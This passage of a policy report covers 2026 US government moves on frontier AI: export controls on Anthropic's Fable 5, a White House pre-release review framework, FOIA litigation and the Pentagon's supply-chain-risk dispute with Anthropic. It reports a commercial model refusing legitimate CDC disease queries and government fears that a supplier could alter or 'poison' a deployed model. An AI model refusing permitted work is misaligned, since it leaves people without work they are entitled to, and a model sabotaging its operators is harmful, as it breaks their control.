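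Four House members, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick about the missing information in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the controls. Anyone judging whether Commerce treated Anthropic like other developers would need the answers.

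Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block a dangerous model under a transparent and fair process set by law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing two days before the directive, and the company repeated its support for a blocking power on 12 June. It objected that this directive had no published standard and came with no written evidence.

Civil-liberties groups objected to the government having this power at all. John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), told The National that AI was heading for a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. He called the government's actions a power grab. His objection would apply even if the facts about Fable 5 justified the directive, because a few officials would still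 be deciding who may use a tool for writing and research.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the directive to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in court in the 1990s. Those cases helped establish that the US constitution protects computer code as speech. The comparison is imperfect because the encryption cases involved people who wanted to publish their own code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells its models' answers. A free-speech challenge to the directive would probably have to rest on the public's right to receive those answers. Hoefer reads the history differently and considers it settled since the 1990s that governments can control the export of code.

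In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, speechmap makes a narrower complaint about the settlement, that Fable 5 returned with limits on its answers that Anthropic had negotiated privately with Commerce, without a published standard or any means of review. Any developer may restrict its own product, but users could not tell whether a refusal reflected Anthropic's judgement or the government's.

### Costs to customers and the lawsuit

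The best-documented customer is Legion LegalTech, an American company that sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It employed developers in Canada, so it would have lost some access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported the company's claims that it had a contractual right to the model and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* quoted the company's complaint that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations.

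These are a plaintiff's claims. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, Legion must have managed without it until 9 June, and Opus 4.8 was still available. But a sudden withdrawal can do damage that a late release does not, for instance when a company has already switched its software to the new model. Security teams also lost a tool, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that an order aimed at attackers had hurt defenders. Neither the plaintiff nor CEPA puts a figure on the losses.

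Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that no existing export category covers access to a hosted model. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off such services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the court never decided.

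Customers had few other options. The letter told Anthropic, not its users, to apply for licences, and a lawsuit is too slow to help much against a ban that lasts less than three weeks. A government that acts quickly and then settles can therefore avoid a court ruling on whether it had the power to act.

The House members had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export-control law sets out for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. On that reading, Commerce could restrict another developer's model in the same way, by letter and without interagency review.

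## The White House framework and its list of trusted partners

President Trump signed an executive order about unreleased AI models on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control directive restricted models that Anthropic had already released. The order invites developers to let federal agencies examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and then to work with the government to choose the first outside users, which it calls "trusted partners".

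Participation in the framework is formally voluntary. OpenAI and the government first applied the idea within a month, before the agencies' deadline for writing the rules. In October, the government refused to publish the rules the agencies had written.

### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a framework.

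The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's cyber capabilities. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called this a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI.

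The test covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to select those partners, whose early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the government's access as an "early look".

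The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer wants its partners to start on 1 March, the government could have access from 30 January. The public might get the model a day after the partners or six months after, because the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases.

Politico published an earlier draft of the order on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences, both in the part about new models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, much longer than the signed order does, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. The signed order also added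 the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

In the example above, a 90-day period would have begun on 1 December and a 14-day period on 15 February. The difference is large for companies that release models often. Anthropic launched three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, about eleven weeks apart on average, and a full 90-day review would have lasted longer than that.

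### Voluntary, with other powers in reserve

The order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore skip the framework without violating the order.

However, that clause applies only to the one section, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Commerce relied on such powers when it restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, and a developer that declined to cooperate might receive a similar letter. Ropes & Gray also warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary review periods and partner tier as "de facto compliance expectations".

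The order states that it creates no right or benefit that a person can enforce against the government in court. A prospective partner, such as a hospital that asks for early access and gets no answer, therefore cannot sue on the basis of the order.

Elsewhere, the order told the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It did not reserve any partner places for these smaller organisations.

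### The first list: GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and, at the government's request, limited access to partners whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model publicly on 9 July.

This was 24 days after Trump signed the order. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the test and the framework, so OpenAI and the officials were working without the completed rules. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government in late June. The claim is made "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff has reason to think something is true but cannot yet prove it.

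On the same day as the GPT-5.6 announcement, Commerce allowed selected organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, a statement supporting the lawsuit, Chavez (2026) put their number at about 100. Two competing developers now had government-vetted customer lists, but only Anthropic's was legally binding, as OpenAI's was based on a request.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers". OpenAI also picks customers, for example when it vets applicants for its security models, so the dispute is about who should choose. Altman has a fair point about competition. If officials admit one bank but not its rival, they give that bank an advantage, and the rival cannot turn to a different government. Companies would also have a reason to lobby for a place on the list.

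A developer is not a neutral judge either. It may favour its largest customers, and it would bear only a small part of the losses if an attacker used its model to shut down a power grid. Officials have better information about foreign hackers and more reason to care about damage to third parties. This supports giving them a say over which applicants are dangerous, but not over which harmless applicants get access.

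Most excluded customers lost little in this case because they waited less than two weeks. The delay mattered more to a company that sells security tools and had a competitor on the list.

### Who has the final say

CNBC reported in July that officials were dictating who got access to new models. The White House replied that cooperation is voluntary and that the companies decide. Each description could be partly true, depending on what officials could do with the names OpenAI shared. If they could only read the list, OpenAI chose its customers, but if they could remove names, both sides chose. If they could also add names, the government had most of the control.

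The best evidence came months later, in the government's response to Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised an index of documents the government withheld. The index includes 28 records, mostly emails, informing AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. According to the government, the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the White House.

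This suggests that developers submitted their customers' names and officials replied with the ones they had cleared. The earliest record dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement. CNBC's account of the final decision seems closer to the truth, since a customer apparently needed the government's clearance. The White House can still say that companies decide whom to propose and whether to take part.

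The government has published neither the lists that developers submitted nor the lists that officials returned, so it is unknown how much officials changed them. Their approval was a formality if they cleared every name, but they were shaping the market for the newest models if they rejected half. The records average fewer than two pages each, which leaves little room for reasons if they also contain long lists of names.

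It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. The order has no penalty for refusing, and OpenAI may have welcomed the chance to test a strong model on a small group. But the government made its request while Anthropic's two best models were offline because of the Commerce letter. Any developer in OpenAI's position would have had to consider whether refusing might lead to the same treatment, even if no official threatened it.

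### A framework that few people have read

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the main open questions: how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was truly voluntary. The White House finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August. Publishing it could have answered all three questions, but officials decided to describe it only to invited companies.

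Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, those companies may have learned little beyond what they already knew from their own dealings with officials.

Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source AI companies from its conversations. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* described an industry fear that such firms would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Officials had nevertheless told AI companies about plans for a public event later in August to promote the framework.

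Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Under a licensing regime, a company needs permission to release a product. Anthropic came close to that situation in June, when it could not offer Fable 5 to foreign nationals until Commerce lifted its controls. The description fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI cooperated with a request and released the model to everyone two weeks later. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether a developer must wait for the government's agreement at any stage.

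The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme "may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies that wanted to join could not find out how.

### The call for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from the left and the right, including Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate business, so their agreement suggests the complaint is about secrecy more than the review itself.

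The signatories made three main arguments:

- The government gets early access to powerful technology and may be able to restrict the public's access, so people should know the rules.
- Sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.
- Congress was considering its own AI laws and needed to see how the existing review worked.

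They accepted that the government might have good reasons to keep some portions secret. They asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier compared the framework to bank regulation in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. The group argued that outside auditors need to know how a regulator defines a violation and that savers need to know their bank must meet strong standards. US regulators publish the rules for banks but keep their examinations of individual banks confidential. The White House could likewise publish its procedure without revealing how a particular model performed.

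### Thirty records withheld

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September, after the agencies had produced none. The nonprofit argued that delay would make the records useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and officials may choose new partners each time. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has a history of using its regulatory power to play companies off against each other, so the public should not have to trust its choices blindly.

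The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. The 30 records, 60 pages in all, were:

| Record | Date | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 pages | National security; cyber information-sharing law; privileged government communications |
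| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; cyber information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The government's use of the national security exemption for the framework is hard to reconcile with what an official said earlier. The exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain some classified passages. If only some passages are classified, the law requires the government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them.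 The government maintained that it could not separate anything.

The exemption for privileged communications also seems a weak basis for withholding the framework. It mainly protects advice and debate inside the government before a decision, but the framework was finished and officials had already described it to companies. The exemption fits the draft order much better because the draft includes discussion between White House officials and government lawyers.

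That draft, which predates the signed order by nine days, is also the only record the government offered on the framework's legal basis. The public therefore still has no official explanation of which law allows the government to clear a company's customers. The government may not need a specific law if developers take part voluntarily, but it would need one to force them.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. A judge could order the government to release some of the text or could accept its reasons for withholding it.

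By December, the White House was publicising a different arrangement with the same large developers, a voluntary accord on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a 3 December meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The White House announced deadlines for the companies to hire external auditors and have board committees review their compliance. The article does not mention the release framework, but the accord shows that the White House can publish what it expects of AI companies when it wants to.

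### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, two months after the White House completed the framework, Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and at first restricted access to it. Google was among the companies due to be briefed on the framework. The launch could therefore have followed the framework's sequence of government testing, access for trusted partners and public release.

The withheld records cannot confirm this. The index does not name the models or developers, and its last entry dates from 17 September, 13 days before the announcement. Officials could have cleared partners for Argon by then, later, or not at all.

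Google may also have limited Argon's initial release for safety, capacity or commercial reasons, as other developers did with their models long before the order. A limited release is therefore poor evidence of government involvement, and the link between Argon and the framework remains unproven. Other customers could not tell whether Google or the NSA was keeping them waiting.

### Does secrecy favour large companies?

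Chavez makes the fullest argument that it does. He co-founded the start-up studio super{set}, which creates and invests in AI companies, and says he has never before had to make investment decisions under federal rules that outsiders could not read. His start-ups build on other companies' models, so they can lose an essential input if the government restricts one of those models. Unlike new companies, established ones may know the rules and have staff who deal with officials.

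He contrasts this with privacy law, under which he also built companies. Those rules were demanding but public, so businesses could design products to comply, which they could not have done without reading the rules. Some start-ups made money by helping others comply.

This testimony comes from an investor with an interest in the outcome, and he names no company that he decided not to create because of the framework. His one concrete example is his own firm, which sells software that sends each task to the most suitable frontier model. He says the secrecy since June has made this harder because the software depends on knowing the models' abilities. A company with early access to a new model could adapt such software to it before competitors could test the model.

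Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, focuses on developers instead, since only large companies had seen the framework. The harm to small developers is probably limited for now, because few of them can train a model strong enough to reach the NSA's threshold. A small developer that doesn't know about the review may release its model sooner than a large one that takes part. But it would risk a sudden order from the government, which may make investors reluctant to fund it.

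The harm to customers is more immediate. If officials choose partners from developers' customer lists, they may never consider an organisation that is not already a customer. Large companies with direct contracts would be on OpenAI's list, but a rural hospital that gets its AI through a software supplier might not be, even though the order mentions rural hospitals as organisations that need help.

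The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is convincing for the test itself, because publishing a test that includes unpatched flaws or the NSA's own methods would help attackers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

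The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework:

| Information | Reason to keep it secret | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| The test and its threshold | Could help attackers, or help developers avoid the review | Developers have to ask whether their model is covered |
| Partners' names | Attackers could target their accounts; customer lists are confidential | Outsiders cannot check for favouritism |
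| Criteria for partners and how to apply | A hostile applicant could tailor its story | Suitable organisations cannot prepare or apply |
| Steps and deadlines for developers | Little, if the test stays secret | Uninvited developers cannot decide whether to take part |

Protect Democracy's complaint seeks the unclassified rules, the conditions for taking part, the names of those involved, and an account of how officials decide who gets access. It does not ask for the classified test or the threshold. The coalition also accepts some secrecy. The strongest security argument for secrecy therefore applies to information that the main critics have not requested.

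The order also makes a secret threshold less of a problem, because a developer can ask whether its model is covered. To use that option, a small company needs to know whom to contact, how long the answer will take and what it must hand over, but not the threshold itself. Publishing those details would remove much of the large companies' advantage without revealing anything about the test.

Whether to publish the criteria for partners is a harder question. A front company for a foreign intelligence service could use published criteria to prepare a convincing application. But Anthropic faces the same danger and still publishes the requirements for its verification tiers. Officials can also investigate applicants beyond what the published criteria require. Secret criteria give some extra protection, but they also keep out honest organisations that would have qualified.

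The government has more reason to withhold partners' names than the criteria, because a public list could make the partners targets, as with Glasswing. It could instead publish how many organisations applied and how many it cleared, broken down by sector and size. The public could then see whether community banks and local utilities were getting places, without learning who the partners are.

Secrecy may also weaken the review it is supposed to protect. The government wants to examine every model with dangerous cyber capabilities, but a voluntary review can cover only developers who know how to join. An uninvited company could train such a model and release it without NSA testing.

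An organisation that wants early access cannot apply through a public process or rely on the order in court. If partners come from customer lists, its best chance is probably to become a direct customer of the developer and ask the developer to nominate it. This is easiest for organisations that already spend a lot on AI.

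## Contracts with US agencies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government helps choose who else may use some frontier models. It is also a customer, and its agencies have unequal access. In late February 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use a Claude model. By mid-April the NSA was reportedly deploying Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. The unequal access comes partly from purchasing and security rules that apply to every supplier, and partly from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two limits on military use.

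### From a contract to a classified network

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged nearly free offers from several developers in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged agencies $1 for the first year. Anthropic's agreement covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. The low price makes it easy for an agency to start using a model, but once its staff rely on it, the agency is in a weak position to negotiate terms for the second year.

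These offers were for federal bodies. A state health department or city water utility generally has to negotiate its own contract and do its own security review, often with very few specialists.

An agency needs security approval as well as a contract before it can put government data into a model. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services and sets stricter requirements for more sensitive data. The Pentagon adds its own scale, called impact levels. An approval applies to a service as it runs in particular data centres, such as the cloud regions that providers reserve for government customers. A model can therefore be on sale to the public before any agency may use it for sensitive work.

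Claude received FedRAMP's High authorisation and the Pentagon's levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These are the highest certifications for unclassified data. The order, by Judge Rita Lin, gives an unusually detailed public account of Anthropic's government work. It also shows that agencies can still decide for themselves after a central approval, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still considering whether to authorise Claude eight months later.

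Deploying models on classified networks is harder because the developer needs a security clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on such networks. Agencies that do no classified work don't need a developer with this clearance, and a young company may not be able to wait for it.

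Users of classified networks may also wait longer for new versions. A Claude model cannot be updated piece by piece the way ordinary software can, so Anthropic has to supply a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it before anyone may use it in operations. When a developer releases a new model every few months, long testing could leave an intelligence analyst with an older model than the public can buy.

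### A government-only model

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work allows uses that the commercial policy restricts, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

An agency without the special version can run into safeguards meant for the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a contract and a good reason to ask about diseases, but it was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

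Claude Gov also gives the customer the control that a host usually has. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Once the military has the model, the usage policy binds it only by contract, and Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if someone told the company.

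### The two limits Anthropic kept

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar awards. That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

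Anthropic agreed to give up most of its usage restrictions. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance concerned what a government should do, while its argument about weapons was mostly about what Claude could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible what lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records about people than its staff could read, and a model could read all of them. On weapons, the company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people.

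Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential to national security.

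Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

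The talks continued despite the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed it, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the designation does to contractors

A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of work that other companies do for it. The government had normally reserved the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. In Anthropic's case it took four overlapping measures:

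| Measure in 2026 | What it stopped | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Claude by any federal agency | California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | California court blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement law, 3 March | Supply of Anthropic products for the Pentagon's national security systems | California court set it aside |
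| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | D.C. appeals court upheld it; still in force |

Under Hegseth's post, a company that makes radar software for both the Navy and civilian airports could not have used Claude even to write advertisements for the airport product. The surviving FASCSA measure allows that use but requires the company to keep Claude out of its Navy work.

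That is harder than cancelling a subscription, because the company or a subcontractor may use a coding assistant that another firm built on Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones, and to check carefully what they certify to the government. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing code that Claude had already helped to write.

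The measures also affected work unrelated to the military. Before Lin's first injunction, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 enterprise customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The dispute did not ruin the company, which was valued at almost $2 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November. But the courts had blocked the broadest measures since March, and a smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win such an order.

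The ban did not cover state and local governments, because Trump addressed only federal agencies. A state tax office could keep using Claude after the US Treasury had stopped. But a state university that does research for the Pentagon is a contractor and has to follow the same rules as other Pentagon contractors.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Challenges under one of them, FASCSA, go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's court in San Francisco heard the rest of the case and temporarily blocked the measures before it on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's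 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures before her were unlawful. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that an American company that openly states its contract terms does not fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

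The government's technical case had narrowed by then. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version, and that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would miss such a change.

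On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under FASCSA. That statute has broader wording, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

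The different wording can explain why only one designation survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public, while the D.C. majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

There is evidence for both explanations. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's insistence on its terms as one reason the risk had grown, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as another. Anthropic's insistence on its terms could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain well why Hegseth ordered contractors to end even their civilian business with the company. That order looks much more like punishment. Lin's account of the motive is therefore most convincing for the widest measures, and less so for the narrower exclusion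 before the D.C. Circuit.

The courts also differed on how much power Anthropic had over the model. Lin emphasised that the company could not enforce its limits once the Pentagon had the model, while Katsas emphasised that it could build limits in beforehand through training. Both are technically right. But the refusals that the D.C. Circuit relied on are weak evidence if they mainly involved agencies using the commercial version, as the CDC was. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

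The Pentagon had a stronger example in Michael's court declaration. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. No commander could depend on such a call during an attack. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its product.

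Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern applies to other AI developers too, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, their main protection is that the defence secretary must also find a risk to national security and conclude that no milder measure would be enough.

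On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises its argument that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

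Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence of the odds without knowing how many similar requests the court turned down. Even a victory would not restore Anthropic's Pentagon business, since Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

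### Mythos at the NSA

In April, news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model. The department was treating Anthropic as a security threat at the time. The FASCSA designation was in force, and the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems.

Other parts of the government changed course too. NASA ended at least some access to Anthropic's services around the end of February, but the April reports named it as another agency deploying Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was dropping all Anthropic products. Five weeks later, he and other officials were urging banks to test Mythos. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing procedures to let more agencies use it.

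Lin's first injunction partly explains this, because it freed civilian agencies from Trump's order. But it did not affect the FASCSA designation, and it is unclear whether the NSA had a formal exemption. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos's ability to find and patch software flaws made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The remark appears in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on the partisan site Freedom Bunker that quotes his interviews at length.

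His distinction has some logic. A government worried about refusals could reasonably accept Mythos for examining code, since an analyst who meets a refusal loses time but can try another tool, and still reject Claude for a missile defence system, where people may die if it refuses a task.

The distinction does not hold for the sabotage that Michael's memo described. A hostile company's model would be especially dangerous at the NSA, where it might see unpatched flaws in the government's own systems. Lin observed that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such work with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk. The NSA's reported use therefore undermines the original accusation far more than it does the argument about reliability.

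The separation was clearer by November. When Michael was asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said the department was not using it for "war activities" or for the uses Anthropic refuses to permit. His answer did not rule out other uses, but he did not list any.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's case is based on elections. Voters choose the president and Congress passes the laws, but a company's executives answer to neither voters nor Congress. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A supplier that could approve or reject individual operations would have great power over a war without being responsible for its outcome.

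Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. In June he said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such use would not have violated the two limits. The limits therefore left most military decisions to the government.

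The "all lawful uses" standard is only as protective as the law. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite, and the executive branch often interprets its own surveillance powers in secret. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore, in practice, accepting the customer's view of what is lawful.

The case for a supplier's right to refuse is strongest where the supplier knows more than the customer. Anthropic has tested how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserves weight, although the Pentagon can run its own tests. Anthropic has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Its objection there is moral, and companies may ordinarily decline to take part in something they consider wrong. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back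 Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

The two principles are compatible as long as either side can end the deal. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one, so the government could have pursued any lawful use with a different model. The designation went further by also restricting what other companies could buy.

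Michael answers that contractors build the weapons, so any limit in their software also limits the military. This justifies a rule about the software that goes into weapons. It is a weaker reason to remove Claude from a contractor's routine paperwork on a Pentagon project, and it does not justify the ban on civilian business that Lin struck down.

The right to refuse a contract also means less when very few companies make frontier models. If they all accept the Pentagon's clause, no supplier's refusal restrains the government, but if they all reject it, a few executives can deny an elected government something that Congress permits.

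### Oversight of both sides

Congress could settle the two disputed uses by law, for example by requiring a human decision before a weapon kills or by restricting the use of AI to search Americans' records. Suppliers would then have less reason to write their own limits, and the phrase "all lawful uses" would be clearer.

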